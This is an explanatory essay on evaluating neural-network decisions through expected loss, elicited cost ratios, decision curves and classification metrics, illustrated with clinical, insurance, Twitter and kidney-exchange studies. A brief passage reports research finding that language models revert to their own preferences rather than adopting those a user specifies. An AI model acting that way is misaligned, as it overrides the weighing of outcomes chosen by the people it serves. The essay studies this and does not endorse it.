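# Judging whether neural networks make good decisions: decision quality and human preference as measures

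## Decisions, consequences and two kinds of preference

A decision is a choice among actions that someone makes before knowing their consequences. In decision theory, a field shared by statistics, economics and philosophy, a good action is one that best serves the stated aims, given what the decision maker could know at the time. Neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, now take part in many such decisions. Some estimate a patient's risk and leave the rest to a clinician, while others recommend treatments, route insurance claims or steer cars. Developers usually test them by benchmark accuracy (the share of test cases in which the system's answer matches a label) or by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A system can do well on both tests and still choose badly when some errors do far more harm than others.

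### From a prediction to a decision

"This patient has a 30% chance of having the disease" is a prediction, while "Order the test" is a decision. We can check the prediction by looking at many similar patients, about three in ten of whom should have the disease. But whether 30% is high enough to justify the test depends on how a missed case would affect the patient, what the test costs, and how much discomfort and worry it causes. *Developing clinical prediction models* notes, for example, that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment when the predicted ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is at least 10%.

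A decision problem consists of a set of available actions, the states the world may be in, and a loss for each pair of action and state. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use a similar definition, with scores in place of losses, and add the information that links what the decision maker sees to the state of the world. They found that, of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best action.

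For the patient, suppose that a missed case costs 9 and a needless test costs 1, in whatever unit, and that the other two combinations cost nothing. (A warranted test costs something too, of course; leaving that out keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Action | Disease (30%) | No disease (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Do not test | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The last column is the expected loss: the cost of an action averaged over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write it as

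$$L(a,p) = p\,\ell(a,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(a,0)$$

where $p$ is the probability of disease and $\ell(a,1)$ and $\ell(a,0)$ are the costs of action $a$ with and without the disease. Testing gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and not testing gives 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.7. Regret is the expected loss of the action taken minus that of the best available action, so a clinician who tests has a regret of zero and one who sends the patient home has a regret of 2.0. In everyday speech regret is a feeling that comes afterwards. Here it is a difference between two averages, and one can calculate it before anybody knows whether the patient is ill.

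If the loss from a missed case were only 2, not testing would have an expected loss of 0.6 and would be better than testing, even though the prediction is the same. With the original losses, the two actions have equal expected loss when the chance of disease is 10%, which is the decision threshold for this problem.

Benchmark accuracy can rank the worse of these actions higher. For 1,000 patients like this one, a system that calls everyone healthy and tests nobody matches the eventual diagnosis 700 times, with a total loss of 2,700. A system that calls everyone diseased and tests them all matches it only 300 times, but its total loss is 700.

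The entries in the cost table must also be costs that the action causes. A prediction model does not necessarily contain that information, and more data or a more flexible network does not solve the problem. *From algorithms to action* argues that in cancer care, a model may accurately predict how patients fare under the current treatment policy and still have unknown value for choosing a treatment, because using the model to choose changes the policy.

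### How a neural network comes to decide

Many networks need a rule, added by people, to make decisions. The network produces a score, often a probability, and the rule chooses an action by comparing the score with a threshold. *Thyroid Cancer Central Lymph Node Metastasis Risk Stratification* describes a deep-learning model (a network with many layers) that estimates the risk that a thyroid cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Surgeons would remove the nodes only if the risk exceeded a threshold based on the benefits and drawbacks in their clinic. Every patient in the study had undergone the removal, and a threshold of 0.2 would have spared 37.9% of them. Language models, which are networks trained to continue text, can read a description of a case and name an action without showing a score. Any weighing of errors then takes place inside the network or in the text it produces before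 answering. A user can still specify in the instructions how bad each kind of error is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) expresses the same trade-off as a probability threshold of 33%, as a rule that missed cases count twice as much as false alarms, and as a bet at 2:1 odds. Someone who maximised expected utility would act the same way under all three wordings, so any systematic difference in the model's choices comes from the wording. Both approaches produce a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and the evaluator can ask the same questions about it.

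### Why one outcome does not settle the matter

At a 30% risk, testing is the better action, even though seven out of ten patients turn out to be healthy and not to need the test. An evaluator who graded each decision by its result would therefore mark the better action wrong most of the time. Hullman and her co-authors give the example of a study in which participants see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking an umbrella is not a mistake just because the day turns out dry. To judge the decision fairly, an evaluator should compare it with the best choice available to someone who had only the forecast.

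People find it hard to keep this separation. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reported five experiments in which evaluators knew the result as well as everything relevant that the decision maker had known. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of those who have it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average after a success than after a failure.

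The third experiment used money and a fair roulette wheel, which makes it harder to believe that the ratings differed because students imagined the decision maker knew something more, as they may have with the physician. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. Taking the certain $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so even results that never happened made a difference. In the fifth experiment, students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose card decks for them. The classmate first drew from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a losing card than after a winning one, so the loser was, if anything, the better decision maker. But after wins, 13 students became more willing to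 delegate and one became less willing, while after losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. This result is much firmer than the original one from 20 students, though it rests on a single scenario. Most participants also thought that outcomes should count, whereas seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked in their first experiment said they should not. The students' answers had made the effect look like a lapse from a rule people accept, and the later responses complicate that interpretation. Only 44 of the later participants leaned towards not counting outcomes, and even they rated the decision higher after a success.

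Outcomes can still be used as evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate ways to do so. First, an evaluator who knows less than the decision maker did may reasonably take a disaster as a sign that there had been warnings. Second, the outcomes of many similar decisions provide evidence about the probabilities. If six in ten of the patients to whom a network assigns a 30% risk turn out to be ill, the network's probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning that they disagree with observed frequencies. This second use is very valuable when thousands of decisions have been logged.

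In insurance, evaluators have to work without such a run. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) considers a system that sends each claim either to ordinary handling or to specialist review. When the system chooses, nobody knows how severe the claim will prove or whether it will end in court, and it may take years to find out. A claim that looked routine on all the evidence can deteriorate, and a badly handled one can settle quietly. If the insurer later builds a test set by labelling every decision that ended well as "correct", the labels will partly reflect luck.

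### Four measures

Evaluators have four main ways to measure how well a system decides.

Judging a network's decisions by their agreement with labels requires a set of labelled cases and a reason to trust the source of the labels. This measure does not account for the size of each error, and when the labels record outcomes, it can score a poor decision that turned out well by luck as a good one.

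Weighing the consequences of decisions requires a table that states how bad each one is, like the patient's, along with good probabilities or a sound estimate of what each action leads to. This method doesn't test whether the table is right, so a system can score perfectly under a table that the patients would reject.

To check whether a system's choices are consistent with its beliefs, an evaluator needs the choices, usually the system's stated probabilities as well, and an explicit standard such as maximising expected utility. This check does not show whether the beliefs are true. A system that wrongly puts our patient's risk at 2% and therefore skips the test is still consistent.

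Human ratings require only raters and some outputs to compare, so they are the easiest of the four to collect for open-ended answers. They leave out whatever the raters cannot see or do not work out, which often includes the consequences of a decision.

The available measure often depends more on circumstances than on principle. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a later study of insurance claims, Helzner (2026) tested language models for consistency because no answer key existed. Building one would have meant asking experts, at some expense, what they would choose, and the key would have depended on which experts he asked. He notes that the two assessments can disagree, since a consistent system may have different values from those in the key, and a system that matches the key on one problem may make choices elsewhere that are inconsistent with one another.

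Ratings can also differ from consequences. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports that a language-model judge ranked highest the system whose decisions had the worst outcome scores, apparently because that system recommended too many interventions, at length and with confidence. Because the judge was not a person and the outcome scores came from a computed reference instead of real results, the preprint is better evidence that such a reversal can happen than that it is common.

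### Two meanings of "preference"

"Preference" means different things in work on costs and work on ratings. A patient who would accept up to nine needless tests to avoid one missed case has a preference between consequences. This preference belongs in the cost table and helps define a good decision. A rater who reads two answers about that patient and picks one has an output preference, a judgement that one answer or action is better than another. Output preferences are a way of rating a system, and the rater may have no stake in what happens to the patient.

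Suppose one answer recommends the test in a single flat sentence, while the other is a warm, well-organised page, with references, that advises waiting. A rater could easily choose the second, because the difference between 0.7 and 2.7 appears in neither answer and surface features influence such choices. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both human judges and language models acting as judges. This matters for training as well as evaluation, because developers train preference models to predict raters' choices and then use the predictions to train other systems. Output preferences are good evidence about decisions only to the extent that raters work out what each answer would lead to and weigh those consequences as the people affected would.

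Preferences between consequences are hard to measure. A stated preference is what a person or model says it values, or how it says it weighs consequences. A revealed preference is the weighing that best explains the choices actually made. Suppose a clinician says that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, but sends home the patient with a 30% risk. Her choice minimises expected loss only if a missed case is less than about 2.3 times as bad (0.7 divided by 0.3). Or she may privately put the risk below 10%, in which case the choice fits her stated weighing. One choice cannot separate these explanations, and many choices may not be enough. In Helzner's simulations of choice under uncertainty, realistic amounts of data left both beliefs and values poorly determined, because the two traded off so closely against each other.

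The same gap between stated preferences and actual choices appears in language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) infers from a model's choices which attributes of the options drove them, and compares the result with the model's answers to explicit questions. The two methods agreed more closely on which option the model would choose than on the attributes behind the choice. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) looks for the preferences that best explain a model's reported probabilities and decisions together. According to Sun and colleagues, it finds that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of faithfully adopting the ones a user specifies.

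## Setting the costs: whose preferences define a good decision

The patient with a 30% risk should have the test because a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, but nobody measured that figure. An evaluator needs such a figure before scoring a system, and should write it down before the results come in, since anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that favours the system they prefer. Only the ratio of the two losses matters for the choice between testing and waiting. If a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a needless test, testing has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of disease is above $1/(1+r)$, which is 10% when $r$ is 9.

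### Four ways to obtain the ratio

The quickest method is direct weighting. The evaluator asks patients how many needless tests they would accept to avoid one missed case, or has them divide 100 points between the two errors. This takes a minute, and anyone can see where the number came from. But respondents can answer without thinking about how bad either error would be. They may give "missing a disease" 90 points whether the disease is minor or fatal. An interviewer can reduce this problem by describing both outcomes in detail, and can check the answer by asking the question in reverse. If a patient would accept nine needless tests to prevent one missed case, but would also accept one missed case to spare five people a needless test, the two answers are inconsistent and don't establish a ratio.

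In the standard gamble, which comes from utility theory, people make choices instead of stating weights. The interviewer gives the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, then finds out how much risk of the worst outcome a person would accept to avoid an outcome in between. For our patient, the best outcome is being healthy and untested, and the worst is having the disease without knowing it.

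The interviewer first offers a choice between a needless test for certain and a gamble that leaves her healthy and untested unless she is unlucky, in which case she has the undetected disease. When the chance of bad luck is 20%, she takes the test. At 1% she takes the gamble, at 10% the test and at 3% the gamble again. At 5% she cannot choose, so a needless test has a value of 0.95 and costs her 0.05. The interviewer then offers a disease that doctors catch early, for certain, against a gamble between full health and the undetected disease. She is indifferent when the chance of full health is 45%, so the caught disease has a value of 0.45. Missing it would take her from 0.45 to 0, and 0.45 divided by 0.05 is 9. (The later questions are necessary because the disease is bad even when doctors find it. The cost of a missed case should include only the harm that finding it would have prevented.)

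These answers already weigh outcomes against probabilities, as an expected-loss calculation does, but small changes in them can change the decision. If she had been indifferent at 4% instead of 5%, the ratio would have been 11.25, and at 6% it would have been 7.5. The decision threshold would then lie between about 8% and 12%, which makes no difference to a patient at 30% but could change the decision for one at 10%. People also handle small probabilities badly. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list this among the well-known departures from rational choice, along with loss aversion and sensitivity to wording. If our patient reacts to a 5% risk as though it were 10%, her actual loss from a needless test is 0.10, and her ratio is 4.5. Some people refuse to gamble with their health at all, and the method then records their loss from a needless test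 as zero.

Instead of asking patients, an analyst can look at what experts have done. Suppose the records show each patient's estimated risk and whether the clinician ordered the test. The risk at which clinicians test half of their patients marks their threshold, and a threshold of 10% implies a ratio of nine. Clinicians are not perfectly consistent, so analysts usually assume that better actions are only more likely. In the most common version, which Tan and colleagues describe, the probability of a choice $c$ is

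$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where $U$ is utility (here, minus the loss) and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With expected losses of 0.7 for testing and 2.7 for waiting, and $\beta = 1$, a clinician would test about 88% of the time. The analyst runs this backwards, searching for the costs that make the recorded choices most probable. Researchers use the same approach to infer the costs implied by a language model's choices.

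The method is attractive because these choices had real consequences, for which somebody was responsible. But the inferred costs also reflect habits, fear of lawsuits and shortages of equipment, and the method cannot easily separate a clinician's costs from her beliefs. A more serious problem, which Tan and colleagues cite from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), is that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to do as badly as possible.

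Finally, a public body may have already set the costs, often without stating them. For example, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence set a 10% threshold for cholesterol-lowering treatment. Read as a decision threshold, this counts an untreated future heart attack or stroke as nine times as bad as an unnecessary course of treatment. A guideline is public, treats similar cases the same way and gives people somebody to complain to. But it applies one ratio to patients who differ in how much they mind taking a daily tablet, and its threshold may reflect a budget as well as a judgement about harm. Official weights can also be hard to understand. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that committees set the priority weights in most kidney exchanges, often opaquely and ad hoc. The US-wide exchange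 considered many factors, including which hospital had registered a patient.

### When people say one thing and choose another

Asking people what they want and watching what they do ought to give similar answers. Social media companies mostly rely on watching. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. This treats engagement as a revealed preference, on the assumption that people who linger on a tweet want more like it.

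*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) checked this against what users said. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Unlike hired raters, the participants were judging feeds they would read themselves.

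Users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (the usual spread of answers about the latest tweets). They liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). In Twitter's own experiments, the same kind of ranking had made people spend more time on the platform. So ratings and time spent give conflicting measures of preference, at least about politics. But the audit's participants rated these tweets instead of browsing them, so nobody observed the same person spending time on a tweet and then saying that she did not want it. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

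*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation that does not assume the company is greedy. At a party, a guest eats nearly all the potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. The paper models a user as two decision makers. One is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The other looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform and, when the impulse is absent, whether to leave.

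Let $\bar v$ be the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while it is still interested, and $W$ the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item, its interest continues with probability $q$, and the item triggers the impulse to go on with probability $p$. A visit has two phases. While the interest lasts, for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item. Afterwards impulse alone keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs her $W$. The expected value of a visit and its expected length are therefore

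$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and she stays away altogether if the value would be negative. Taking $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$ gives:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
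| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that sees only the number of items cannot tell the last two feeds apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits, and it peaks at exactly the point where she gets nothing from her visits. A compelling item can still be good for her if it appeals to both selves, and then engagement and value rise together for a while.

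The argument shows that a well-meaning platform could go wrong in this way, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the real ones. Most people would probably accept that for potato chips, but the Twitter results make it harder to accept for politics, because they suggest that what people ask for on reflection can also be biased. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, the selection became less angry and less partisan. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

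The same problem arises whenever an evaluator infers costs from behaviour. If clinicians accept a network's recommendation 95% of the time, they may agree with how it weighs errors, or they may be clicking through alerts at the end of a shift. A small follow-up survey asking what they think of those decisions would help to distinguish these explanations. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that platforms could learn a lot from small amounts of data beyond engagement.

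### Choosing who gets a kidney

A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when their own donors are willing but incompatible. Software searches for the swaps, and several sets of swaps may give the same number of transplants. Unless somebody decides which patients should come first, the choice between those sets depends on details of the software.

Freedman and colleagues tried to learn this from the public. They asked 100 people online which characteristics ought and ought not to count, and kept the three that most people named as relevant: age, health-related behaviour and general health. The question had used age as an example, which presumably led more people to name it. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol either once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise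 healthy or in remission from skin cancer.

To turn 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient $i$ a score $p_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The young, healthy, light drinker received a score of 1, the same patient with skin cancer 0.24, and the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer 0.003. The model predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second 81% of the time, since 1/(1 + 0.24) is about 0.81.

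Such scores can't be used directly as costs, because they measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much is at stake. If everyone thought one patient slightly more deserving, that patient would win every comparison and get an enormous score. The researchers likewise note that when one patient's score is more than four times another's, saving the first is not necessarily four times as important. They also had no data on whether people would rather save two patients of one kind or three of another. So their algorithm first maximizes the number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties.

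Using the weights only to break ties still changed which patients were matched. In 20 simulations of five years each, both the standard and the adapted algorithm matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. The researchers called this a proof of concept and did not recommend using the weights. For a real exchange, they wanted patients, donors, surgeons and others to take part in setting them.

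Their respondents saw each pair only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated the same six comparisons in every session with the layout changed. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants almost never changed their minds about the three easy comparisons. On the three controversial ones, they picked their usual patient 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six. Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

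The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. The small gap between these figures is slightly misleading, because the models of different people drew on all of their sessions and so had more data. It is better to compare the 79.6% with the agreement between models fitted to simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule without error, which was 88.6%, about nine points higher.

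A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports the basic finding. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The team also trained neural networks to predict each person's choices. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and fitted models both shifted most than for the steadiest group. A language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of only five points, but it predicted every group worse than the individual networks did. For the least steady people, errors also grew with time since training in three of four tests.

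Some of that error is unavoidable. If a person picks her usual patient 85% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual choice will still be wrong 15% of the time. A score for predicting her choices therefore mixes the model's mistakes with her own inconsistency. Using only easy comparisons would give more consistent answers, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the close calls show where a person's boundary lies. An evaluator also cannot dismiss the inconsistency as harmless indifference, because the choice matters to the patients.

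A change of mind may also be an improvement. Many of the steadier participants in the larger study relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and should also collect people's reasons. All of these participants were members of the public judging invented patients over a couple of weeks at most, so doctors or people on a waiting list might change their minds more or less often.

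### Whether preferences are the right standard

Tan and colleagues think that better measurement would not be enough. They reject what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, equates rationality with satisfying preferences, and aims to build AI systems that satisfy them.

The paper's first objection is that people construct preferences out of reasons, and a ranking discards those reasons. Freedman's respondents tended to pass over heavy drinkers, perhaps because they expected the kidney to help a drinker less, or because they thought a drinker deserved it less. A hospital could accept the first reason and reject the second, and the two would lead to different choices for a patient whose drinking had no effect on the transplant. A second objection is that some values cannot be traded at a fixed rate. Someone who must choose between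 poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. A standard gamble would still require that person to give a number. A third objection is that expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but not acceptable, so a respondent who ranked patients by race could pass every consistency test. The paper proposes instead that AI systems be held to standards that suit their social role, and that everyone with a stake in the matter negotiate those standards.

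One reason to defer to the people affected is that every decision relies on somebody's weighing of the outcomes. A doctor who overrules a patient's ratio as unreasonable is applying his own, and he will not have to live with the result. Freedman and colleagues add that ethicists support many rival theories, that imposing any one of them is hard to justify, and that most are too vague to program. Expertise also helps less than one might hope, because surgeons do not learn in medical training how much weight to give the fact that a patient has small children.

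The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues accept preference-based methods for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, and deciding whether to test one patient is such a task. She bears the consequences of both kinds of error, so her considered ratio is hard to improve on. Kidney allocation is different because the survey respondents were dividing something among other people. Anyone who defers to those affected has reason to distrust weights from an online survey that did not seek out patients or donors. Here it makes sense to agree first on which characteristics may count, as Freedman and colleagues did on a small scale, and then to ask people what rule they could defend to the patient who loses out.

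### When the costs remain in dispute

People with a legitimate say will often still disagree, in which case an evaluator can report results over a range of costs. Suppose two systems each assess 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have the disease. System A misses 60 of them and orders 100 needless tests, while System B misses 20 and orders 300.

| Cost of a missed case, in needless tests | Total loss, System A | Total loss, System B |
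|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 238 | 346 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 |
| 7.5 | 550 | 450 |
| 11.25 | 775 | 525 |

System A is better when the ratio is below five, and B is better when it is above five. Our patient's ratio is uncertain, but B is better across the whole range from 7.5 to 11.25. A clinician whose choices imply a ratio of 2.3 should prefer A, and further testing of the two systems will not resolve that disagreement. Averaging the ratios would hide the disagreement. If half the patients have a ratio of 2 and half a ratio of 12, the average of 7 favours B for everyone, although A would be better for half of them. Decision curves extend this comparison across a range of thresholds.

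Freedman and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their kidney weights. They replaced the scores with evenly spaced, almost equal ones that kept the patients in the same order, and the simulated matches barely changed. Disagreement over how far apart the patients' scores should be would therefore have mattered little in that exchange. The check did not test changes to the order, which could matter a great deal.

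The range of cost ratios should be based on evidence of how much answers differ between people and how much one person's answers change from day to day. If the range is so wide that every system ranks first at some ratio within it, the evaluator can still publish the ratio at which the ranking changes, and readers can compare it with their own.

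## Turning prediction accuracy into the value of decisions

Once somebody has settled how bad the two errors are, an evaluator can work out when a prediction should lead to action, and how much a model's predictions are worth to the people it assesses. Let $c_{FN}$ be the cost of a missed case (a false negative) and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). When the probability of disease is $p$, acting has an expected loss of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, since it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Not acting has an expected loss of $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is better when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

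$$p > t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

This $t$ is the decision threshold, which was 10% for our patient. Liu, Wei and Lehmann derive the same formula from utilities in *Applicability Area*. Because $c_{FN}$ includes only the harm that treatment would have prevented, a severe disease can have a high threshold if its treatment isn't very effective.

Some analysts instead choose the threshold from the data, by maximising the sum of sensitivity (the share of ill people the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it doesn't flag). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) objects that this treats the two shares as equally important and implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, the proportion of people who have the disease. If half the patients were ill, the threshold would be 50%, even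 if a missed case were much worse than a false alarm.

### Two models and 1,000 people

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have a disease and that a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Model A flags 340 people, 90 of whom have the disease. Model B flags 70 people, 50 of whom have it.

| | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost at 9 to 1 | Cost at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
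| Model A | 10 | 250 | 74% | 340 | 260 |
| Model B | 50 | 20 | 93% | 470 | 70 |
| Treat no one | 100 | 0 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 | 900 |

B is right far more often, but its missed cases alone do 450 units of harm, more than all of A's errors together. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, B does less harm than A, and A does more harm than having no model. The two models do equal harm when a missed case is 5.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

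Net benefit puts this comparison on a scale where zero means treating no one:

$$NB = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives and $n$ is the number of people. Since $t/(1-t)$ equals $c_{FP}/c_{FN}$, nine false positives cancel out one true positive in this example. Model A has a net benefit of 0.090 − 0.250/9 = 0.062, and Model B has 0.050 − 0.020/9 = 0.048. Model A therefore does as much good as a model that finds 62 ill people in every 1,000 with no false positives. Net benefit also equals the prevalence minus the total cost divided by $n\,c_{FN}$ (for A, 0.1 − 340/9,000), so at any given threshold it ranks models in the same order as total cost.

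A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for each model, along with the two default policies of treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006, and Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe it as a compromise. Measures such as accuracy say little about clinical value, while a full decision analysis is too unwieldy for routine use. A few points on the curves for our two models look like this:

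| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.028 | 0.045 | −0.125 |
| 30% | −0.017 | 0.041 | −0.286 |

A is the best choice at thresholds of 5% and 10%, and B is the best at 20% and 30%. At 5%, B is worse than treating everyone, and at 30%, A is worse than treating no one. The table treats both models as fixed yes-or-no tests. When a network gives each person a probability, the analyst recounts the true and false positives at every threshold, and the model flags fewer people as the threshold rises.

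Van Calster and colleagues plot a curve from real patient data for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than both defaults across that range. The data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. All 894 had surgery, so the researchers knew every diagnosis, whereas in many datasets past decisions leave some labels missing. At a 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers.

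### What other measures assume about costs

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) matches common measures to the decisions they suit. The match depends on whether the evaluator knows the threshold in advance, and on whether decisions are independent or people compete for a limited number of places.

Accuracy is a suitable measure when decisions are independent and both kinds of error are equally bad, so that the decision threshold is a predicted probability of 50%. In prostate cancer screening, a missed case may lead to death, while a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Ranking screening models by accuracy treats these two harms as equal.

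The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an ill person and 0 for a healthy one. It doesn't look like a measure of decisions, but it is one. Suppose a model gives an ill patient a probability of 30%. Everyone whose threshold is above 30% would leave her untreated. If we scale the two costs so that they add up to 1, the cost of missing her is $1-t$ for someone whose threshold is $t$. Adding up these costs for every threshold from 0.3 to 1 gives $0.7^2/2$, which is half her squared error. The Brier score is therefore proportional to the average loss over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with each threshold counting equally. (Flores and colleagues call this loss regret, but they measure it against perfect foresight, not against the best action available at the time.)

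Log loss, which developers most often minimise when training classification networks, averages the same losses but weights each threshold $t$ by $1/(t(1-t))$. A 1% threshold gets about 25 times as much weight as a 50% threshold, so log loss suits decisions where one error is far worse than the other.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on how the model ranks people. Flores and colleagues recommend it when places, such as intensive-care beds, are rationed and nobody knows yet how many there will be. If the number is known, every model fills the same number of places, so the one that gives more of them to ill people has both fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms. The comparison then doesn't depend on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm.

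Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Liu and colleagues are among those who say the same of AUC, but AUC works differently. When a model is calibrated and places are not rationed, its AUC reflects an average loss across decision thresholds, and the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. Flores and colleagues take this result from David Hand (2009). If the model gives most people a risk near 2%, thresholds near 2% dominate the average, whether or not any patient would choose them.

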